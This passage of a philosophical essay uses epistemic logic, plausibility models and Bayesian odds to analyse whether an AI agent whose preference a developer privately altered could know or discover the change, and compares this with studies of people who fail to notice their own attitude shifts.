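We can also model the user's uncertainty. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) represent observers who don't know everything about their situation. Their models can mark several worlds as candidates for the actual one, and a statement counts as true only if it is true at all of them. For a user who doesn't know what the developer did, the candidates are (w, change) and (w, skip). Bg is true at both, so the user can predict the answer without asking. But g is true at only one,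 so the user can't tell whether the answer is correct.

If the agent knew its preference in the evening, the answer is still good evidence of what it preferred then. It is also evidence of what the agent prefers now for anyone who has reasons, other than the agent's beliefs, to think that the agent has stayed the same since.

### Public, partially observed and private changes

We can model a change the agent watches, or one it merely suspects, by changing the agent's arrows between the events. The table compares three cases in which the agent correctly believed g in the evening and the developer then made g false.

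| | Publicly observed | Partially observed | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's arrows from change lead | To change | To change and to skip | To skip |
| When it believes φ afterwards | It believed that change would make φ true | It believed that φ would be true after either event | It believed that φ would be true after skip |
| What it believes about its preference | That it no longer prefers thorough reports | Neither that it does nor that it doesn't | That it still prefers thorough reports |
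| What it believes about its own position | Correctly, that it is right | Correctly, that it is unsure | Wrongly, that it is right |
| Its sincere answer | "Not thorough ones any more" | "I can't tell" | "Thorough ones" |
| Its answer if the developer had changed nothing | "Thorough ones" | "I can't tell" | "Thorough ones" |

The agent's answer depends on whether the developer changed anything only in the public case. An agent that suspects a change has the same arrows from both events, so it also has the same beliefs after either, and its answer of "I can't tell" doesn't help a user work out which event happened. But the unsure agent does describe its own state of mind correctly and warn the user to look elsewhere, whereas after a private change the agent answers confidently and gives no warning.

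The agent may also see only part of what happens. In another of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's examples, Bill watches Anne lift the cup but cannot see the coin, and he suspects that she may have turned it to tails. An agent that sees the developer log in, but not what the developer then does, is in a similar position. Or the agent may know that the developer reversed either its preference for thorough reports or its preference for formal language, but not which. It then believes that it has lost one of the two, without believing this of either one in particular.

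In the partially observed case the agent gives up a belief, which standard event models allow only because the fact itself may have changed. When no fact changes, these models work by eliminating possibilities, which can add beliefs about facts but not remove them. Suppose someone tells the agent that perhaps it never preferred thorough reports. This should make the agent unsure, although its preference hasn't changed. Belardinelli (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, models such hedged announcements by changing the arrows directly, and extends the method to private and partly private announcements. A developer's vague warning could therefore leave the agent unsure either because it thinks its preference may have changed since it last knew it, or because it thinks it may have been mistaken all along.

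### Why the private case needs belief

The private case is impossible if the arrows stand for knowledge and form an equivalence relation. There are only two equivalence relations on two events. One is the public case, where the agent can tell change from skip. The other is the partially observed case, where it cannot tell them apart, so arrows run in both directions and each event has a loop. The arrows in the private event model do not form an equivalence relation, because one runs from change to skip but none runs back, and change has no loop. Adding the missing arrows would produce the partially observed case.

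An agent that starts with a loop at every world and every event can become ignorant of its preference but never wrong about it, however many worlds or events are added. By the second rule of product update, an agent with a loop at w and a loop at e also has one at (w, e), so this agent still has a loop at every world after the update.

Van de Pol and colleagues chose KD45, the usual logic of belief, over S5 for this reason. Their subject is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, which psychologists often test with the *false-belief task*. In the usual version, a child watches someone put a toy away and leave the room. Someone else then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. That person and the altered agent are both wrong because an event they didn't observe changed a fact they had a belief about. The agent's case is unusual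 only because that fact was its own preference.

KD45 places three conditions on an agent's arrows. At least one arrow must lead from every world. If arrows lead from u to v and from v to x, one must also lead from u to x. If arrows lead from u to both v and x, one must also lead from v to x. The agent's arrows in the private event model meet all three conditions. Product update preserves the last two, and it preserves the first here because skip can take place in every world. So if the agent's beliefs were consistent and introspective in the evening, they still are in the morning, and the agent can't discover the change by looking for an inconsistency in its beliefs.

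The morning model also depends on who draws it. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with ASP Updates* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro, 2019) defines a belief model as one in which arrows lead from every world to every world except one. The agent's arrows in the morning have this form, and the exception is the world it is actually in. But the paper's models take the point of view of the agent doing the planning, who cannot mark any world as the actual one. An altered agent modeling its own situation would have no reason to include (w, change), so it would draw a single box, Thorough, with a loop. Only someone else, who knows or suspects what the developer did, can draw the other box.

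### Why an agent cannot overlook a public suggestion

Van Benthem and Liu's suggestions, which delete links from a preference order, are the best-known way of changing preferences in this kind of logic, but they cannot represent a private change. Writing ♯φ for the suggestion of φ, van Benthem and Liu prove a principle equivalent to

[♯φ]Kψ ↔ K[♯φ]ψ.

The agent knows ψ after the suggestion exactly when it knew beforehand that the suggestion would make ψ true, because there is no other event it could mistake the suggestion for. So if a suggestion is certain to make ψ true, the agent knows this beforehand and knows ψ afterwards. But in the private case, [change]Bφ is equivalent to B[skip]φ, so the agent believes φ after the change exactly when it believed beforehand that φ would hold after skip, a different event.

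Replacing knowledge with belief doesn't remove this obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that van Benthem and Liu's logic doesn't require equivalence relations. But a suggestion leaves the agent's arrows unchanged, whatever their properties, so the order of the belief and suggestion operators could still be swapped, as it can with knowledge.

Van Benthem and Liu also define a *product upgrade*, in which agents have preferences between events as well as between worlds. After the upgrade,

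(s, e) ≤ (u, f) if and only if s ≤ u and e ≤ f.

This adds a choice of events that an agent might confuse, which the suggestion lacked. We can use it to build a private suggestion, although van Benthem and Liu do not give this example. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a world with a thorough report and a world with a short one. Following their treatment of suggestions, we split the suggestion of short reports into two events, one for each world, and let the agent rank the event at the short world above the event at the thorough world. We then add skip, which the agent doesn't compare with either event, and draw all the agent's belief arrows to skip.

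After the suggestion, the link in favour of the short report remains, but the link in favour of the thorough one does not, because the events are ranked the other way. The agent now strictly prefers the short report. Both links remain between the two skip worlds, and the agent believes it is in one of these worlds, so it believes that it is still indifferent.

However, product upgrade cannot produce the reversal in the original example. A link exists afterwards only if one existed before, so an agent that strictly preferred thorough reports could lose that preference but could not gain the opposite one. This version of product update also doesn't change basic facts, so it couldn't make g false. Van Benthem and Liu describe other operations that do add links, but these change the order throughout the model at once, and an agent cannot overlook them, just as it cannot overlook a suggestion.

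### From a single fact to a ranking

Treating the preference as a single fact, g, kept the proof short, but if g is false, we can't tell whether the agent prefers short reports, is indifferent, or can't compare the two. To describe a reversal we need a ranking, and it is harder to let an event change a ranking without the agent noticing.

Van Eijck considers almost exactly this case in *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision*. An agent prefers not-p to p. An event reverses this preference, but the agent can't tell the event from one in which nothing happens. Van Eijck asks how the agent should compare a not-p world where the reversal took place with a p world where nothing happened. He concludes that the question has no answer, because one event reverses the order and the other preserves it. He avoids the problem by requiring that events an agent can't tell apart change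 its ranking in the same way.

That requirement rules out private modification. In one of van Eijck's own examples, an agent forgets everything and the others notice, but the agent believes that nothing has happened. He admits that this example breaks his rule and may lead to incoherent models.

The trouble arises because, in this part of van Eijck's theory, the ranking also defines what the agent knows and believes. The agent can't tell two worlds apart if it ranks one against the other, and it believes whatever is true in the top-ranked worlds. Any two worlds that the agent can't tell apart must therefore be ranked against each other, even if only one contains the reversal.

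The altered report-writing agent doesn't need such a comparison. If each world has its own ranking of reports, change reverses the ranking inside (w, change), skip preserves the ranking inside (w, skip), and no ranking runs from one world to the other. This is not van Eijck's solution, and it works only if we keep the ranking separate from the arrows for belief. We then have to specify:

- a list of outcomes to rank, such as a thorough report and a short one, which are not themselves worlds;
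- a ranking of these outcomes at every world, including worlds the agent wrongly believes in;
- for each event, a rule that turns the old ranking at a world into the new one.

We must also check that each rule produces a proper ranking. Reversal does, because reversing every comparison keeps the order reflexive and transitive. Other rules may not, and van Eijck warns that adding links to an order can stop it from being a proper ranking.

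If the list of outcomes is finite, the event models of van Ditmarsch and Kooi are sufficient. We need one fact for each ordered pair of outcomes, "x is at least as good as y", and the event gives each fact the value that "y is at least as good as x" had before, changing all pairs at once. Suppose "thorough is at least as good as short" is true and the converse is false. If we change the first fact and then use its new value to change the converse, both end up false, and the agent can no longer compare the reports. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that a sequence of single changes can always replace a simultaneous one, but their proof adds facts to store values along the way.

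The proof that beliefs stay the same also applies here, because it didn't depend on how a change affects the facts. If the agent believed in the evening that it ranked thorough reports above short ones, it still believes this after that ranking is reversed.

Changing numerical values can also reverse a preference. *Preference Change and Information Processing* (Liu 2006) assigns values to both worlds and events, and a world's value after an event is its earlier value plus the event's value. News that the government will build a park near one of two apartments might add a point to that apartment's value. Suppose a thorough report is worth 3 to the agent and a short one is worth 1. Adding 5 to worlds with short reports reverses the preference, since the values become 3 and 6. Subtracting 5 from worlds with thorough reports also reverses it, since the values become −2 and 1.

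The addition and the subtraction lead to the same choice of report, but they give different answers to van Eijck's question. With the addition, a short report after the change is worth 6, more than the 3 that a thorough report is worth if nothing happened. With the subtraction, the short report is worth only 1. Assigning numbers answers the question, but the answer doesn't affect which report the agent writes. That is a reason to prefer separate rankings at each world for this problem, unless the strength of the agent's preferences also matters.

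### What the result depends on

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that, if agents start with consistent beliefs, any consistent statement about facts and beliefs can be made true by some event, so it is unsurprising that some event leaves an agent wrong about itself. They regard this result as a weakness as well as a strength, because it means the present situation puts hardly any limits on what may come next. The model of the altered agent therefore shows that the agent's state of mind is coherent, and what follows from it. It is not evidence that a developer could produce that state in a real agent.

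The developer would have to change the agent's preference without changing its beliefs. We assumed this was possible when we let the change affect only g. In a real agent, the same mechanism might produce both its choices and its beliefs about them, so changing one would change the other. The developer would then need a different event model, and the proof wouldn't apply.

We also assumed that the agent has no suspicion of a change. Possible-worlds models don't represent degrees of suspicion, so an agent that thinks a change barely possible has an arrow to a world where it happened, and ends up as unsure as an agent that thinks a change likely. In a model with probabilities, the agent's confidence would fall gradually as its suspicion grew. An agent that gave a change a 1 per cent chance would remain about 99 per cent confident that it preferred thorough reports. If the developer had in fact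 changed that preference, this agent would be much closer to the private case than to the partially observed one, even though it had some suspicion.

In the event model, what the agent believes is happening also doesn't depend on what it expected. Suppose the agent was convinced in the evening that the developer would alter it overnight. In the model, it would still believe that skip was happening, and would wake up believing it had not been altered. A more realistic model would let the arrows between events depend on the agent's earlier beliefs.

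The agent also did not examine its preference again between the change and the user's question. If it examined the preference each time someone asked, or watched itself write a report, that would be a further event that could change its beliefs.

Finally, we assumed that the agent's answer reflects only its beliefs. But an agent that has come to prefer short reports may also have come to prefer short answers. If it used to explain at length why it valued thoroughness and now replies "Thorough ones", the short answer gives the user a clue that its preference has changed, even though its belief about that preference has not.

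## How could the agent find out that it has been changed?

The privately altered agent has the same beliefs it would have if it had not been altered, so it can't discover the change by reasoning from those beliefs. It needs new information. Someone who knows what the developer did could tell it, or it could examine its preference again or notice what kind of reports it writes.

### Being told

Suppose the developer truthfully tells the agent, "You don't prefer thorough reports." Logicians usually represent an announcement by deleting every world where it is false. Here that deletes Thorough and leaves Short, the agent's actual world. The agent's only arrow from Short led to Thorough, so no arrows remain.

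With no arrows, the agent considers no world possible. It believes a statement when the statement is true in every world it considers possible, so it now believes every statement, including g, "not g", and that two and two make five. The announcement was true and the agent accepted it, but we can no longer use the model to work out what the agent thinks or how it would answer a question.

The logician Sonja Smets, in *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics*, shows the same thing happening with a coin. A referee, Charles, secretly looks at the coin and sees heads. Alice suspects nothing, so she considers possible only worlds where he doesn't know which side is up. When he tells her privately that he knows it is heads, this rules out every world she considered possible, and she ends up believing everything. Smets explains that the standard method handles false beliefs well until new information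 contradicts them.

We could have the agent ignore any announcement that contradicts its beliefs. Its beliefs would stay consistent, but it would still be wrong about its preference. Or the agent could treat the announcement as making the change instead of reporting it, as if the developer had said, "From now on, you will prefer short reports." The agent would then correctly believe that it doesn't prefer thorough reports, as it would after any publicly observed change. However, it would think its preference had only just changed, so it couldn't explain the short report it wrote an hour ago.

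### Ranking worlds by plausibility

For the agent to accept the news as news, it needs other worlds to fall back on. Alexandru Baltag and Smets provide them in a chapter of Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)* (2008). In their *plausibility models*, an agent ranks the worlds it can't rule out from most to least plausible. This ranking is separate from its preferences, since an agent may well think that what it wants is unlikely. The ranking determines what the agent believes and knows:

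- The agent **believes** φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds it can't rule out.
- It believes φ **given** ψ if φ is true in all the most plausible of those worlds where ψ is true.
- It **knows** φ if φ is true in every world it can't rule out.

An agent's belief given ψ is a kind of plan for what to believe if it learns ψ. The agent can have such a plan while thinking that ψ is false.

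Agents rank events by plausibility, as they do worlds, and the *Action-Priority Rule* combines the two rankings. If an agent can't tell worlds s and t apart, and can't tell events e and f apart, then (s, e) is more plausible than (t, f) if e is more plausible than f, or if the events are equally plausible and s is more plausible than t. Baltag and Smets consider only events that don't change the facts, but they note that their approach extends easily to events that do.

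Suppose the agent knew g in the evening and regards change as possible but less plausible than skip. In the morning it can't rule out either (w, change) or (w, skip), but it finds (w, skip) more plausible. It therefore believes that g is true and that nobody has altered it, and it still answers "Thorough ones". But *given* that g is false, it believes that someone has altered it, because (w, change) is the only one of the two worlds where g is false. When the developer announces that g is false, the agent rules out (w, skip) and concludes that someone altered it.

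Smets gives a similar example with three children, two of whom have mud in their hair. Each child can see the others' hair but not their own, and their father tells them that at least one of them is dirty. The two dirty children secretly tell each other that they are dirty, then announce that they know it. The third child knows that neither could have worked this out so soon. In the plain model this child would believe everything, but with a plausibility ranking the child realises that the others cheated.

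### Changed, or wrong all along?

The agent drew the right conclusion because it had *known* its preference in the evening. Suppose instead that it only believed g, and thought it possible, but less plausible, that it already preferred short reports. The Action-Priority Rule then gives the following ranking in the morning, with the most plausible world at the top.

| In the evening, the agent preferred | Overnight | In the morning, it prefers |
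|---|---|---|
| Thorough reports | Nothing happened | Thorough reports |
| Short reports | Nothing happened | Short reports |
| Thorough reports | The developer made the change | Short reports |
| Short reports | The developer made the change, with no effect | Short reports |

If the developer announces that g is false, only the top world disappears. In the most plausible remaining world, the agent already preferred short reports and nobody altered it, so the agent is right about its current preference but wrong about its past. If the developer instead announces that someone altered the agent, both worlds without an alteration disappear, and the agent correctly concludes that it used to prefer thorough reports and no longer does. A developer who wants the agent to understand what happened should therefore tell it about the alteration, not just its new preference.

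The agent concludes that its old belief was wrong because the rule ranks every world where nothing happened above every world where something did. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* proposes ranking situations by how many abnormal things they contain instead. If a mistake about oneself and a secret alteration each count as one abnormality, the two explanations rank equally. The agent would then learn that it prefers short reports but remain unsure whether it had changed or had been wrong all along.

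### How the agent takes the news

So far the agent has treated the developer as infallible. Smets also describes two weaker responses, which rerank worlds by plausibility without deleting any. In a *radical upgrade*, all the worlds where the developer's statement is true move above all the worlds where it is false. In a *conservative upgrade*, only the most plausible of the worlds where it is true move to the top.

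To see the difference, suppose the agent thinks it most plausible that nobody altered it, less plausible that the developer reversed only its preference about length, and least plausible that the developer also reversed its preference for formal language. When the developer tells the agent that it doesn't prefer thorough reports, either kind of upgrade leads it to believe that the developer reversed only its preference about length. The agent then learns from a reliable log that the developer never reverses one preference without the other. It now concludes that the developer reversed both if the upgrade was radical, but goes back to believing that nobody altered it if the upgrade was conservative.

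The developer might also say, "You prefer short reports, but you don't believe that you do." This is true when the developer says it but becomes false once the agent accepts it. Logicians call such statements Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The agent should conclude that it *was* wrong about itself, not that it still is. Baltag and Smets likewise interpret beliefs conditional on a statement as beliefs about how things stood before the agent learned it.

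### Unlikely, or never considered?

An agent that thinks modification unlikely and one that has never conceived of it both say they prefer thorough reports, but they would respond differently to a hypothetical question such as "If it turned out that you preferred short reports, how would you explain it?" The agent that thinks modification unlikely can reply that someone must have altered it. The agent that has never conceived of modification has no explanation to give, because it considers no world where it prefers short reports. However, the question may also make that agent think of modification for the first time.

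In Baltag and Smets's models, the actual world is always among those an agent can't rule out, so a true announcement never leaves the agent without any worlds. This also means the models can't represent an agent that has never conceived of what actually happened. The repair therefore works only for agents that already allowed for the possibility of being modified. Giacomo Sillari's chapter in the same book models people who realise that there may be things they are unaware of. Such an agent might conclude that something it had never thought of must have happened, even if it couldn't say what.

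Plausibility models also help with Voorbraak's result, which seemed to rule out the altered agent's false belief that it knows its preference. Baltag and Smets trace a similar paradox to a confusion between two kinds of knowledge, the strict kind defined above and *safe belief*, which is a belief the agent would keep no matter what truths it learned.

The agent's belief that it prefers thorough reports is safe if nobody altered the agent, but not if the developer did, because then learning the truth about its preference would overturn the belief. The agent believes in both cases that its belief is safe, so after the change it is mistaken about that. It isn't mistaken about whether it has strict knowledge. Because it can't rule out the change in either case, it doesn't strictly know that it prefers thorough reports, and it knows that it lacks this strict knowledge.

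### Looking inward

The agent could also try introspection. *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) treats introspection as something an agent does, whereas most logics treat it as a property that an agent has or lacks. An agent may know something without knowing that it knows it, and then reflect and realise that it does. The paper represents this reflection as a change to the agent's arrows.

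Two of the operations give an agent positive and negative introspection, respectively, about everything at once. Each adds arrows until the agent meets the corresponding condition of KD45. For example, the operation for positive introspection adds a direct arrow wherever a chain of arrows already leads from one world to another.

These operations can have unwanted effects. Suppose p is true in every world the agent considers possible, but an arrow leads from one of those worlds to a world where p is false. The agent then knows p without knowing that it knows p. The positive operation adds an arrow straight to the world where p is false, so the agent stops knowing p instead of realising that it knows p.

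Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada define positive introspection about a single statement. An agent that knows a statement can remove every arrow from a world where the statement is true to a world where it is false. If the statement is about plain facts, the agent still knows it afterwards and also knows that it does.

None of these operations helps the altered agent, although they apply to beliefs as well as knowledge because the models place no conditions on the arrows. The first two add nothing because the agent's arrows already have the properties these operations are meant to produce. The agent can introspect about g because it believes g, but this changes nothing because there is no arrow from Thorough to Short to remove. It can't introspect about "not g" because it doesn't believe that.

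More generally, if all of an agent's arrows lead to worlds where g is true, these operations cannot give it a consistent belief that g is false. Adding arrows can at most make it unsure about g, and any arrows left after a removal still lead to worlds where g is true. The operations improve an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, but the altered agent's were already correct.

In an earlier paper, *Dynamic Epistemic Logics of Introspection*, Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada find it remarkable that introspecting about a statement affects a model in much the same way as hearing it announced, although one is self-reflection and the other is communication. But they point out that an announcement has to be true, whereas an agent can introspect only about what it already knows (or, in this case, believes). So the developer can truthfully announce "not g", but the agent can introspect only about g.

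To correct its belief, the agent would have to do something whose outcome depends on the preference itself. We can represent the possible outcomes as two events that the agent can tell apart: *finding thorough*, which can happen only if g is true, and *finding short*, which can happen only if g is false. At Short, only *finding short* can happen. An agent that considers only Thorough possible then has no arrows left, just as when someone tells it the truth. An agent that knew g in the evening and thought a change possible but unlikely concludes from *finding short* that someone altered it.

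But we stipulated that these events depend on g. We could have made them depend on Bg instead, so that the agent consults what it already believes about itself. The altered agent would then find "thorough" and take this as confirmation. Both kinds of agent would sincerely say that they had examined their preference. We can describe either kind in logic, but only experiments can show which description fits a particular agent, such as a language model.

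An agent's introspection might also depend on its actual preference but sometimes be wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone reversed its preference for long reports, and that introspection gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If it finds that it prefers short reports, the chance that its preference was reversed rises to 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 per cent. It would need more evidence to conclude that it had been changed, which it might find in the reports it writes.

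### Watching its own choices

A single short report doesn't prove that the agent's preference was changed, because an agent that prefers thorough reports may still write a short one when there is little to say. Suppose an agent with the old preference writes a short report with probability 0.1, and an agent with the new preference does so with probability 0.7. The agent knows these figures and initially thinks the probability that someone altered it is 0.05.

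Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply using odds. The odds that someone modified the agent start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526. Each short report is seven times as likely if someone modified the agent, so it multiplies the odds by 7. After three short reports, the odds are 0.0526 × 7³, or about 18 to 1.

| Short reports so far | Odds of modification | Probability of modification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
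| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.95 |

We can check this by imagining 1,000 such agents, 50 of them altered. We would expect about 17 of the altered agents to write three short reports in a row, but only about one of the other 950. So an agent that finds it has written three short reports in a row has probably been altered.

A thorough report is evidence against modification, but it is weaker than the evidence a short report gives for it. An unaltered agent writes a thorough report with probability 0.9 and an altered one with probability 0.3, so each thorough report divides the odds of modification by 3. If one follows three short reports, the probability of modification falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Only about a third of altered agents begin with three short reports, so an altered agent may need more than three reports to discover the change.

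The agent has no special advantage here, because a user with the same reports and figures would reach the same conclusion. People may sometimes learn what they want in a similar way, by noticing what they do.

Plausibility models can't represent evidence building up like this. Each short report could be either an exception by an agent that prefers thorough reports or the ordinary choice of an agent that prefers short ones. If the agent finds the second explanation more plausible, it concludes under the Action-Priority Rule, after a single short report, that someone altered it. If it finds the first at least as plausible, it never reaches that conclusion, however many short reports it writes.

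### When watching doesn't help

If the agent gives modification a probability of zero, no number of short reports will change its mind, because zero times 343, or any other number, is still zero. An unaltered agent sometimes writes short reports too, so the reports are consistent with its beliefs, and it concludes only that something improbable has happened. It would put the probability of three short reports in a row at one in a thousand, and of ten in a row at one in ten billion.

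If the agent is certain that it prefers thorough reports, it can't use Bayes' theorem to update when it is told that it no longer does. It gives the announcement a probability of zero, so the theorem would require dividing by zero. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) avoids this by using a theory of conditional probability in the style of the philosopher Karl Popper, which lets an agent that is certain of a claim still have a view on what is probably true if the claim is false. But this doesn't help the agent learn from seeing that its reports are short. Short reports have a probability above zero, so the usual calculation applies and the probability of modification stays at zero.

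The agent also has to see its choices. If it keeps no record of what it writes, the probability stays at 0.05. The probability also stays at 0.05 if users always tell it how long a report should be, because altered and unaltered agents would then write short reports equally often.

Even if the agent sees its choices, it may attribute them to something other than a change in its preferences. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05 that it has been modified. It assumes that its users were in a hurry, and that for a hurried user an unaltered agent writes a short report with probability 0.6 and an altered one with probability 0.9. Each short report then multiplies the odds of modification by only 1.5. After three short reports, the probability of modification is about 0.15, and the agent needs eight before it considers modification more likely than not.

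If the users really were in a hurry, this calculation is right. But if the agent makes up the hurry after seeing each report, it is counting the same excuse twice, because the original figure of 0.1 already includes occasions when an unaltered agent has a reason to be brief. The agent might also attribute the short reports to slips. Delgrande and Levesque model agents that can inadvertently carry out the wrong action, such as pushing a button they didn't intend to push. But an agent that treats every short report as a slip will learn nothing about its preference.

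Finally, the developer may also have altered the agent's memory. If the agent remembers its three short reports as thorough ones, each memory divides the odds of modification by 3, and the probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.002. The agent has applied Bayes' theorem correctly but has become more confident that it was not modified, which is false. If the developer instead makes it remember always having preferred short reports, it is right about its current preference, but its reports no longer give it any reason to suspect a change.

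Baltag and Smets's plausibility models don't cover agents whose memories have been altered, because their update rule assumes perfect recall. To find out that it had been changed, such an agent would need a record that its developer hadn't altered, such as a user's copies of its old reports, and a reason to trust that record more than its own memory.

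## Do people notice when their own preferences have changed?

The altered report-writing agent keeps giving its old answer because it answers from what it already believes about itself, but people may not work that way. Philosophers have long disagreed about how a person knows what she wants, and their four main accounts lead to different expectations about someone whose preference has changed without her noticing.

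Suppose Marta has preferred big parties to small dinners for years and has often told people so. Over one winter this preference reverses, and she doesn't notice. In spring a friend offers to organise her birthday and asks whether she would like a big party or a small dinner.

### Four accounts of how people know what they want

According to inner-sense theories, people detect their desires much as they detect an ache or the position of their legs. John Locke wrote of an internal sense in the seventeenth century, and David Armstrong later proposed that one process in the brain scans others. On this view, Marta's preference for dinners causes her to believe that she has it. If the detecting process works, she answers "a dinner". If it is damaged, or hasn't operated since the winter, she answers "a party". Because a cause can fail to have its usual effect, these theories allow for mistaken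 beliefs about preferences, but they don't predict how often they occur.

Other philosophers doubt that people need to look inward. Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than your own mind. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you answer a question about yourself by looking through it to a question about something else. Richard Moran argues that people can know many of their attitudes this way, since they form those attitudes by weighing reasons. Alex Byrne applies the idea to desire, arguing that a person who finds an option desirable can conclude that she wants it.

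Marta would then picture a crowded hall and a table with six friends, find the table more appealing, and answer "a dinner". She wouldn't have to remember what she used to prefer. But the method fails when what someone wants differs from what she finds desirable. A person with depression may judge that an evening with friends would be good but have no wish to go. If the winter had changed what Marta chooses but not what she finds desirable, she could think carefully and still answer "a party".

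Krista Lawlor believes that people often have to infer what they want from evidence. In her example, a mother named Katherine wonders whether she wants another child. She notices that she lingers over her son's outgrown baby clothes and feels something like envy when an acquaintance is pregnant, and she concludes from these signs that she does. Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that people interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others, although they have more evidence about themselves, such as feelings, mental images and silent speech.

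If Lawlor or Carruthers is right, Marta will go on saying "a party" until enough signs accumulate, such as leaving a few parties early or feeling relieved when a host cancels. The report-writing agent that counted its short reports could learn only from its behaviour, but Marta might learn something as soon as her friend asks, if her heart sinks at the thought of a full room. How long she takes to notice therefore depends on how soon the new preference produces feelings and how closely she attends to them.

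Sydney Shoemaker defends a *constitutive* account, on which a rational person's desire and her awareness of it are not independent states. He imagines someone "self-blind", who is intelligent, rational and understands what desires are, but can learn of her own only by observing herself from outside. In one version of his argument, a self-blind woman who wanted a small dinner would see that saying "I'd like a dinner" was a good way to get one. She would say it whenever a person with ordinary self-knowledge would, and nothing in her behaviour would show that she lacked such knowledge. Shoemaker concludes that self-blindness is impossible. A constitutive theorist should expect Marta to answer "a dinner". If she doesn't, the theorist should suspect either that she still partly prefers parties or that her rationality has failed her.

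### Remembering an answer and working one out

Marta might also answer from memory instead of using any of these methods, because she has said "I love a big party" so often that the sentence comes to her at once. All four accounts are compatible with this, since nobody denies that people remember facts about themselves. They differ on what happens when she evaluates the two evenings afresh.

The event model of a private modification does not distinguish recalling an answer from working out a new one, because every sincere answer in it expresses a belief the agent already has. Marta resembles the altered agent only if she recalls her answer. If she works out a new one after the change, it can depend on her present preference. She may then answer correctly without realising that she would have answered differently in the autumn.

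The wording of the question probably affects how she answers. She is more likely to recall a description of herself if asked "Are you a party person?" and to imagine the evening if asked "Would you rather have sixty people on Friday or six?" People in a hurry are also more likely to fall back on what they usually say.

But evaluating afresh can change a preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that this happens when people analyse why they feel as they do. They focus on plausible reasons, such as the colour of a painting, that had little influence on them before, and overlook others that had a lot. This changes what they prefer. Marta might list the old friends she could see at a party, because that reason is easy to put into words, and talk herself into wanting one. Her answer would be true when she gave it, but if the new preference had faded by her birthday, the answer would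 be a poor guide to how she would want to spend the evening.

### Which state is the preference?

Constitutive accounts also suggest an objection to the idea that a belief about one's own preference can be outdated. A preference, as defined here, is a ranking that governs what an agent chooses, but beliefs about oneself govern choices too. Because Marta believes that she prefers parties, she hires a hall, invites sixty people and turns down a friend who offers to cook for six. Her belief then seems to govern her choices as a preference would, and it is not obvious why we should say that she really prefers dinners.

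One reply is that it depends on why the belief has this effect. Suppose Marta hires the hall because she wants to enjoy her birthday and expects to enjoy a party. She is using her belief as information, as she might use a weather forecast. We could test this by convincing her that she would now enjoy a dinner more. If she cancels the hall, the belief was only informing her choice. If she keeps it because she still wants a party, she never entirely lost the old preference.

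The test gives no clear result for some preferences. A long-standing vegetarian may avoid meat partly because she thinks of herself as someone who wants to avoid it. If she lost that belief, the preference might weaken too. A model that changes only the belief or only the preference therefore describes her badly. It better describes preferences that people can satisfy without thinking about themselves, such as a preference for quiet rooms.

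Shoemaker's point about asking for what one wants is harder to answer. Marta's friend will organise whichever she names, a party or a dinner, so she chooses between them by answering. If her preference for dinners governs her choices, it should incline her to say "a dinner", even while she believes that she prefers parties. The same would be true of the report-writing agent if the user were going to request whichever kind of report it named. We avoided this problem by assuming that the agent answers sincerely, which amounts to assuming that it cares more about telling the truth than about getting to write short reports.

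That assumption is coherent, but it implies that someone in Marta's position may notice she is tempted to give an answer she considers false, and that temptation is a clue to what she wants. We should therefore expect outdated beliefs to last longest when little depends on the answer, as when a stranger on a train asks Marta whether she likes parties.

The remaining objection is that Marta's state is irrational. Like the altered agent, she hasn't made an error of logic. A constitutive theorist could reply that rational people also adjust their desires to fit together, and Marta can't weigh her wish for a quiet evening against her wish to see all her friends if she doesn't know she has the first wish. This is a real drawback of her mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake is impossible. If the theorist claims only that rational people normally know what they want, Marta can be an exception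 for a few months.

### People whose attitudes had shifted

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, distinguish awareness of an evaluation from awareness that it has changed. Marta could say that she prefers a dinner and sincerely add that she has never cared for parties. She would be right about her present preference and wrong about her past one, the reverse of the altered agent's mistake. Most of the well-known experiments concern mistakes like Marta's, but they measure attitudes (how favourably people regard something) rather than rankings of outcomes.

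In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and his colleague McConnell had people write essays against their own views. People who believe they could have refused such a task typically move towards the position they argued for, and these participants did too. Bem and McConnell then asked them what their attitude had been a week earlier, before the essay. Participants in a control group recalled theirs accurately, but those whose attitudes had moved said they had held their new attitude all along.

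George Goethals and Richard Reckman obtained a similar result in 1973 with high school students and the topic of bussing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. The students stated their views and later joined a discussion group of people who agreed with them. The experimenters had planted someone in each group who argued for the other side, and many students changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, report that the students' memories of their original attitudes were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they had first stated. The psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, adds that students who had originally favoured bussing remembered opposing it, and that the students thought the discussion had mostly confirmed what they already believed.

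Dean rules out forgetting because the control group remembered correctly. But a student whose attitude hasn't changed can give the right answer about the past by reporting what she thinks now. Perhaps nobody in either group remembered much, and everyone assumed their views had stayed the same. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed something close to this in 1989. In his theory, which Wolfe and Williams summarise, people start from their current attitude, consider whether attitudes of that kind tend to change, and reconstruct the earlier one accordingly.

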